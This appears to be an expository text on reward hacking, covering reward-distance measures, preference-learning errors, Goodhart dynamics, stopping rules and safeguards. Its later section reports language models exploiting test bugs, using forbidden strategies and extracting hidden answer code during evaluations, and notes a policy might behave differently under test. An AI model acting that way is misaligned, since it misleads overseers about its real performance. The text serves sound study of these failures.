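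A STARC distance measures how far two rewards are from being equivalent, and soundness extends the guarantee to the proxy's optimum. Completeness does not extend in the same way, because a large distance implies that the proxy reverses or ties some pair of policies whose expected true rewards differ substantially, but the proxy may still be exactly aligned. That pair may also involve randomised policies. The proxy at distance 0.5 reverses no pair of deterministic policies, although it ties "always right" with "switch".

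EPIC's bound still has the advantage of covering unknown dynamics, whereas a STARC distance applies to a single environment. Gleave and colleagues note that no distance can guarantee a minimum loss in every environment, because if the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies earn the same and no choice of reward can cause a loss. STARC distances can be complete only because they use the transition probabilities.

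### How informative the bounds are

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues prove that U exists but don't give its value. For one version of STARC, the bound for rewards that are close in every entry gives a sufficient value. This version normalises each canonical reward by the range of its policy values, and its distance d is the largest difference between corresponding entries. The standardised values of any policy then differ by at most d/(1−γ), so the worst-case loss is at most 2d/(1−γ) of the range, and U = 2/(1−γ) is large enough.

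In the two-state environment, this U is 4. For the proxy that gives 2.001 instead of 2, d is 0.0000625 and the bound on the loss is 0.001, close to the actual loss of 0.00075. For the proxy that rewards only moves from right to left, d is 0.25 and the bound is 4, the entire range. At γ = 0.99, U is 200, but a long horizon usually widens the range of policy values, which makes the standardised entries smaller.

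Typical losses may be far below such bounds, so Skalse, Motwani and colleagues also tested how well different distances track regret. They compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC distance that measures size in the same way as EPIC. Adding up absolute differences, as in the hand-worked example, raised the STARC correlation to 0.873. This is encouraging because regret here involved only optimal policies, which a STARC distance does not single out. However, the rewards were random, and the correlation may be lower for rewards that people write or learn from data.

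Estimates from samples can be poor in larger environments. In Reacher, a simulated robot arm with continuous states, the researchers estimated the distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it as 0.90, when the correct distance is 0. The estimated distances from the true reward were 1.26 for a reward with an added second target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward. These estimates put the rewards in the right order, but a designer who saw only the 0.90 could not have known that the proxy was perfect. The researchers suspect that noise adds up because the calculation sums absolute values.

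The more serious limitation is that computing any of these distances requires the true reward. It can be specified in a benchmark or a proof, but when it is unknown, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing learned rewards with one another and placing more trust in those that form a large cluster, because several methods arrived at similar results. This agreement is weak evidence if the methods learned from the same data, because they may share its errors.

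### Reversals that training is likely to meet

A worst-case loss covers every pair of policies, including many that would never come up in training. Skalse and colleagues suggest a probabilistic version of unhackability, which would depend on how many policies the proxy misorders. That number doesn't reflect how much each misordering matters, since the household robot's proxy reverses a single pair whether the kitchen is worth 3 or 100. The pairs that come up in training also aren't random, so the definition needs assumptions about which policies an optimiser is likely to encounter.

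*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) considers only the policies along a training path. It studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks a model's answers and sometimes accepts wrong ones. The proxy is the probability that an answer is accepted, and the true reward is the probability that it is correct. In the paper's mathematical model of training, the proxy always rises when the true reward falls, so any stretch of training in which correctness falls produces a reversal between its first and last policies.

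This definition separates reward hacking from an increase in the share of wrong answers among those accepted. Suppose correct answers rise from 30 to 40 percent of all answers during training, while accepted wrong ones rise from 10 to 30 percent. The wrong share of accepted answers grows from 25 to 43 percent, but this isn't hacking because both rewards have risen. If correct answers then fall to 35 percent while accepted wrong ones rise to 45 percent, the proxy rises from 70 to 80 percent and the true reward falls. This counts as hacking even if correctness later recovers. The definition is narrower than hackability on all policies, but it makes no exception for small losses.

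*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) limits the size of the error instead. It assumes that the proxy and true values of any policy at distance x from a baseline policy differ by at most e(x), where e never decreases as x grows. If an optimiser can move no further than D from the baseline, the proxy overestimates any policy within reach by at most e(D). The argument for rewards that differ by at most δ then applies with e(D) in place of δ/(1−γ), so the worst-case loss among these policies is at most 2e(D). If e(D) = 0.1 and the proxy prefers one of these policies to another, the preferred policy's true value is at most 0.2 lower than the other's.

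This bound can be much tighter than one that covers all policies, because it ignores errors on policies that the optimiser cannot reach. However, it depends entirely on knowing e. The paper treats estimating e for a real evaluator as a separate empirical problem, and a function fitted to policies near the baseline may be wrong for policies further away.

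## What the standards require of a designer

Most rewards cover a specific task rather than everything that matters to the person who wants it done. Skalse and colleagues treat the reward for a narrow task as a proxy for a true reward that captures broad human values, and conclude that the pair "will invariably be hackable".

In the household robot example, the owner wants clean rooms and writes the proxy reward [1, 2, 3] for cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen. But a half-finished jigsaw covers the attic floor, and cleaning there would ruin it, so the true reward is [−1, 2, 3]. The robot cleans all three rooms. Compared with leaving the attic alone, this raises the proxy value from 5 to 6 but lowers the true value from 5 to 4.

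The general argument relies on the impossibility theorem. A narrow reward gives the same value to two policies that do the job equally well, even if one of them causes damage elsewhere. The broad reward gives them different values, so the two rewards aren't equivalent and must be hackable over all stochastic policies. Skalse and colleagues infer that a reward has to encode broad values or risk being hacked. They doubt that anyone can write such a reward, and suggest alternatives such as imitation learning or maximising reward under constraints. They expect learned rewards to be hackable too, and advise using them to train a policy in a safe, controlled setting, then validating that policy before deploying it.

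"Invariably" is stronger than the theorem supports, because equivalence depends on the environment. If the owner locks the attic, only the bedroom and kitchen matter, and the two rewards agree on both. A narrow reward can therefore be safe when the agent cannot affect what the reward leaves out, though this helps less as agents become able to do more.

Skalse and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from hackability, because training may never reach the policies that form a reversal. Hackability also doesn't show how much is at stake. The robot's proxy is 1-aligned, which the owner may find acceptable, but if the jigsaw were worth 100, the proxy would be only 100-aligned.

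### Small training error, large regret

A designer who can't write down the true reward may try to learn it from examples. Suppose the owner scores individual rooms after the robot has cleaned them, and only 1 percent of the scored examples come from the attic. A learned reward of [1, 2, 3] is right for the other two rooms and wrong by 2 for the attic. Its average error on the data is 0.01 × 2 = 0.02, but a robot that maximises it ruins the jigsaw.

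We can work out when data of this kind are safe, meaning that every learned reward with a small enough average error leads to a small enough regret. The robot treats a room wrongly only if the learned reward has the wrong sign there or is zero. The error for that room is then at least as large as the true value the robot loses by the mistake. If the average error is ε and the room supplies a share d of the data, its error can't exceed ε/d. Adding up the rooms gives

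regret ≤ ε / (smallest share of any room).

In the example, the bound is 0.02/0.01 = 2 and the actual regret is 1. To rule out a mistake in the attic, the owner would need an average error below 0.01. If each room supplied a third of the data, an average error below 0.33 would be enough.

The same reasoning applies to tasks with many steps. If the average error is ε, no single entry of the reward can be off by more than ε/d, where d is now the smallest share of any state-action pair. The earlier result for rewards that are close in every entry then limits regret to 2ε/(d(1−γ)). With 20 states, four actions, equal shares and γ = 0.9, this limit is 1,600ε.

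If the data distribution covers everything, a low enough error is safe. How low depends on the distribution, and no error above zero is safe for every distribution, because the designer may have sampled a harmful action too rarely for its error to show up in the average. A designer can therefore infer little about regret from low error on held-out data without also knowing how often the data include the behaviour that the trained agent will adopt.

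### One unlucky comparison

The attic error could have come from a systematic misunderstanding, but chance is enough. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, give an example with three actions whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The learner sees only which of two actions a person preferred. People in the example choose by the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring action i to action j is

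exp(R(i)) / [exp(R(i)) + exp(R(j))].

They prefer the first action, which is the best, to either of the others about 73 percent of the time. The data contain 1,000 comparisons of the first action with the second, but only one of the first with the third. With probability 0.27, that single comparison favours the third action. The reward that fits the data best then rates the third action infinitely higher than the first, and an agent that maximises it loses the full range of true reward.

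A designer couldn't tell from the fit that the reward is wrong. If the 1,000 comparisons come out in the expected proportions, the average cross-entropy loss (the usual measure of fit) is about 0.583 for the true reward and 0.582 for the wrong one. The wrong reward fits slightly better because it also explains the mistaken answer.

Collecting more data solves the problem if each pair keeps its share of the comparisons. But Zhu and colleagues prove that for any number of comparisons n, there is a three-action problem where the agent loses the full range with probability at least 0.09. In their example, each comparison includes the third action with probability 1/n. For large n, that action then appears in the data exactly once with probability about 0.37, and 0.37 × 0.27 is about 0.10.

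Their analysis also explains why developers often train a reward model for only one pass over the data. After a single step of gradient descent from equal rewards, the learned reward ranks actions by wins minus losses. In the example, the first action would score about 461 and the third at most 1, so one unlucky answer can't make the third rank first. But a good action with few comparisons can't rank first either. The method they propose, iterative data smoothing, gradually replaces each recorded answer with the model's predicted probability, so that rare comparisons lose their influence before they change the reward much. In a language-model experiment that used a larger reward model as the true reward, ordinary training eventually lowered the true reward, while training on the smoothed reward kept raising it.

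### What the data must cover

An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023), distinguishes the accuracy of a learned reward from the quality of the policy trained on it. It considers rewards that are linear in known features. The best-fitting reward converges to the true one when errors are weighted by how well the data cover them. But the paper constructs a problem with four actions in which the policy that maximises this reward has an expected regret of at least 0.1 for any number of comparisons greater than one.

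A pessimistic learner does better. It keeps every reward that fits the data reasonably well and picks the policy whose lowest value under those rewards is highest. In the same problem, its regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. This guarantee requires the data to cover the best policy well, but not every policy. A pessimistic household robot would not clean the attic because it has seen too few examples to be sure that cleaning there is good. If the attic did need cleaning, the robot would miss the value of cleaning it.

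*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) draws the same distinction for reward models in general. Its regret bound for a policy that simply maximises the learned reward depends on how well the data cover all the policies that some candidate reward might favour. Its bound for the pessimistic policy depends only on how well the data cover the optimal policy. The paper also notes that pessimism is harder to implement.

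Coverage matters even when training includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) bounds regret under such a penalty in terms of the learned reward's error on the labelled data and a coverage factor. The paper considers a path of policies from the one trained on the learned reward to the one that would be best under the true reward. The coverage factor is large if any policy on this path often produces outputs that are rare in the data. Since the designer doesn't know the true reward, the paper chooses which outputs to label based on the worst case over a class of plausible rewards. The guarantee therefore depends on that class containing the errors that matter.

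### Why true value rises and then falls

Coverage explains why a learned proxy is wrong in particular places. Whether training reaches those places depends on the path it takes. True value often rises early in training and falls later, a pattern called Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this pattern with the geometry of visit counts.

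The visit counts of all policies form a solid with flat faces, and every corner corresponds to a deterministic policy. An optimiser that always takes the steepest route moves in the direction of the proxy until it reaches a face. It then slides along the face in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, until it meets another face and turns again. If the optimiser starts in the interior and the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, true value rises until the first turn. After a turn, the optimiser no longer moves in the direction of the proxy, so true value may fall.

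The household robot illustrates this. A policy is now a list of three probabilities, one for cleaning each room. The possible lists form a cube, and the probabilities serve as visit counts. The proxy reward is [1, 2, 3] and the true reward is [−1, 2, 3]. The robot starts with a policy of cleaning nothing and follows the steepest increase in the proxy reward.

| Stretch of training | Probabilities at its end (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | J̃ | J | Proxy gain per unit of distance |
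|---|---|---|---|---|
| all three rise | ⅓, ⅔, 1 | 4.67 | 4.00 | 3.74 |
| attic and bedroom rise | ½, 1, 1 | 5.50 | 4.50 | 2.24 |
| only the attic rises | 1, 1, 1 | 6.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 |

The probability that the robot cleans the attic rises throughout, which does damage from the start. The damage is hidden at first because the robot also cleans the bedroom and kitchen more often. Once it always cleans both, it can raise the proxy only by cleaning the attic more often, so true value falls.

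Karwowski and colleagues measured how often optimising a proxy eventually lowers true value in gridworlds, random environments and tree-shaped environments. They built the proxies by mixing the true reward with a second random reward in varying proportions. In 19.3 percent of experiments, true value was lower at the end of optimisation than at some earlier point. The figure depends on how they drew the rewards, so it isn't an estimate for rewards that people write, but it shows that the drop can happen without an unusual environment or a proxy designed to fail.

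### When to stop

The same geometry gives a rule for stopping. Let φ be the angle between the optimiser's next step and the proxy, and let ‖R̃‖ be the length of the proxy, as in the length of an arrow. The step then raises the proxy value by ‖R̃‖cos φ per unit of distance. Suppose the designer knows only that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. In the worst case, the true reward leans directly away from the step, at an angle of φ + θ. The step can lower true value only if this exceeds 90 degrees, which happens when cos φ < sin θ. Training should therefore stop as soon as

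proxy gain per unit of distance < ‖R̃‖ sin θ.

(The printed pseudocode has the inequality the wrong way round, but the corollary it implements has it right.)

For the household robot, the cosine of the angle is 12/14, so the angle is 31 degrees. ‖R̃‖ is √14, or 3.74, so the threshold is 1.93. The gain is above the threshold on the first two stretches and below it on the third, so the robot stops with a true value of 4.5, the highest on its path.

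Up to the stopping point, no step lowers the policy's value under any true reward within the angle θ of the proxy. The proxy therefore never ranks two policies on that part of the path in the opposite order to the true reward. This is a limited kind of unhackability because it covers only the policies visited in training. If the gain per unit of distance never increases during training, as on the steepest route, the rule also selects the policy on the path with the best worst-case value. With a less regular optimiser, the rule may stop training too soon, but the steps before that point still don't lower the true value.

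The stopping rule fails if the owner assumes too small a bound on the angle. With a bound of 15 degrees, the threshold is 0.97, the rule never stops the robot, and the true value ends at 4. With a bound of 40 degrees, the threshold is 2.41 and the robot stops after the first stretch, also with a value of 4. Any bound from about 16 to 36 degrees gives the best result.

When Karwowski and colleagues gave the rule the correct angle in their experiments, it prevented every fall in true value but lost an average of 10 to 44 percent of the reward, depending on the type and size of the environment. The losses were smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. They recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a fall is essential. The angle is one of the STARC distances, so estimating it requires some access to the true reward, for instance through expert judgements. The rule also requires visit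 counts, which are hard to estimate in large environments.

### How often language models exploit a score

In 2022, Skalse and colleagues wrote that reward hacking had usually been avoidable with some care, although Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt had found it in five of nine settings. Several benchmarks have since measured it in language models, but their results differ too much to support a single estimate of how often it occurs.

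*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measures how often models use exploits in tasks with tools. Rates ranged from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and its judges classified the final solution as reward hacking in 57.1 percent of their decisions. The rate was 82.5 percent where the same entities appeared in both training and test data, and 16.3 percent where the data contained no real signal to learn.

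Much of this variation comes from the tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted flaws in 21 text games and found that a model's rate of hacking in one setting did not predict its rate in another, partly because some flaws are easier to find. *EvilGenie* (2025) found far more hacking on ambiguous coding problems than on unambiguous ones. It also found that newer Anthropic reasoning models hacked less, but couldn't rule out that the hacking had just moved to problems harder than those in the benchmark.

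Telling a model what the designer wants reduces hacking only modestly. In *BAITBENCH*, an instruction to produce valid solutions lowered the hacking rate by about 6 percentage points on average, but raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate by 8.3 points.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, advises against pooling such figures. It asks researchers to state whether the model could inspect the tests or scoring code, how many independent runs they made, how they decided what counts as an exploit, and whether the behaviour persists once they close the loophole. It does highlight one comparison within a model family, in which the exploit rate was 0.6 percent for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9 percent for R1-Zero, made from V3 by reinforcement learning. This suggests that optimising against a checker teaches models to look for exploits, though a single pair of models can't establish it.

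These rates measure how readily a trained model takes a shortcut when it meets one, and a designer who reuses the model inherits that tendency. They don't measure hackability, since nearly every score is hackable by the formal definition, and they don't show what would happen if someone trained a model on the benchmark's own score. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapted a set of small gridworlds in which the agent sees one reward and a hidden measure tracks safety. Without any training on the task, leading models earned high visible reward but did poorly on the hidden measure. Some behaviour that looked safe came from misunderstanding the environment.

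A score can also diverge from its purpose when people use it to measure a model rather than to train one. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. The model often exploited bugs in the test environment or used forbidden strategies, and in one case it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted these attempts as failures and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. When METR discarded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of these estimates robust.

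### Five safeguards and what each one needs

A designer with an imperfect proxy can restrict what the agent can do, stop training early, keep the agent close to a reference policy, repair the proxy, or test the resulting policy. Each option requires the designer to know something, but less than the full true reward.

| Safeguard | Standard it can meet | What the designer must know about R | What remains unguarded |
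|---|---|---|---|
| restrict the policies | unhackability or exact alignment on the policies that remain | where the proxy goes wrong | errors among the remaining policies |
| stop early | no fall in true value along the training path | an upper bound on the angle between R and R̃ | everything, if the bound is too low |
| stay near a reference policy | at least the reference policy's true value | the correlation of R and R̃ on the reference policy's behaviour | better policies that lie far away |
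| repair the proxy | at least the reference policy's true value, once training settles | which of two runs is better | behaviour that nobody has compared |
| test the final policy | a minimum true value; ε-value alignment if the optimum is known | how good the observed behaviour is | harm during training, and situations outside the test |

The household robot with the jigsaw shows how different these requirements are in practice.

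Locking the attic makes the proxy and the true reward equivalent on the remaining policies, and the robot reaches the highest true value, 5. The owner has to know that something in the attic makes cleaning there a bad idea, but doesn't need to know whether the jigsaw is worth 1 or 100. Restrictions are therefore useful when people can identify a danger but can't say how bad it is. They can also backfire, as they did when the robot's battery was too weak for it to clean every room.

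Stopping early brings the robot's true value to 4.5, but only if the owner has a reasonable bound on the angle. The rule also can't undo damage that came with earlier improvements, so the robot still cleans the attic half the time. If cleaning the attic were worth less than −13, the angle would exceed 90 degrees and true value would fall from the first step, so the only safe policy on the path would be the starting one.

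For the third option, suppose the reference policy cleans the bedroom and the kitchen half the time each and the attic one time in ten, independently. Its true value is 2.4, and the correlation between the two rewards on its behaviour is 0.95. The lower bound of Laidlaw and colleagues guarantees that cleaning only the bedroom and kitchen would gain at least 1.38, but it can't rule out a loss of 0.31 from cleaning everything, which the reference policy does in only one run out of 40. An agent that used the bound to choose between these two policies would not clean the attic, although it still has the wrong reward. The owner needs a reliable estimate of the correlation, but only the few runs that include the attic reveal the proxy's error.

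The designer can repair the proxy using only the owner's comparisons between runs. The owner prefers a run in which the robot left the attic alone to one in which it cleaned everything, so the correction has to push the attic's reward below 0. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* argues that correcting a few transitions may be enough to recover optimal behaviour, and here correcting a single entry is enough. With a repaired value of −0.1, the proxy is exactly aligned, and it is also unhackable on the eight deterministic policies. It is still hackable when the robot may randomise, because −0.1 badly understates the damage. The repair also depends on which runs the owner sees. If the other run is one in which the robot cleaned only the kitchen, the owner prefers the run in which it cleaned everything (4 against 3). The proxy already ranks these two runs the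 same way, so the comparison leads to no correction.

Skalse and colleagues recommend testing the final policy, which places the weakest requirement on the proxy. The owner lets the robot clean once under supervision, looks round the house and judges the result. It doesn't matter how the robot came to behave as it does. But the test has to measure true value, and an owner who checks only whether the rooms are clean is using the proxy again. An owner who notices the jigsaw learns that the policy is worth 4. That is enough to show that it beats the reference policy, but to show that it is within 1 of the best, the owner also needs to know that 5 is possible.

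Tests can also miss rare failures. If a robot does serious damage in 1 percent of runs, it has about a 5 percent chance of getting through 300 independent trials without a failure. To rule out a failure rate of one in 10,000 with the same confidence, a designer needs about 30,000 clean trials under conditions that match deployment. A policy that can distinguish tests from ordinary use could pass any number of trials and still fail in deployment.

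Repeated testing weakens the evidence further. Suppose a bad policy has a 5 percent chance of passing, and the designer keeps retraining and testing until a policy passes. If all the policies are bad and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of the first 20 passes is 64 percent. This process selects policies that score well on the test, much as training selected policies that score well on the proxy. If the designer runs a fresh set of trials on the policy that passed, and it is bad, its chance of passing again is 5 percent.
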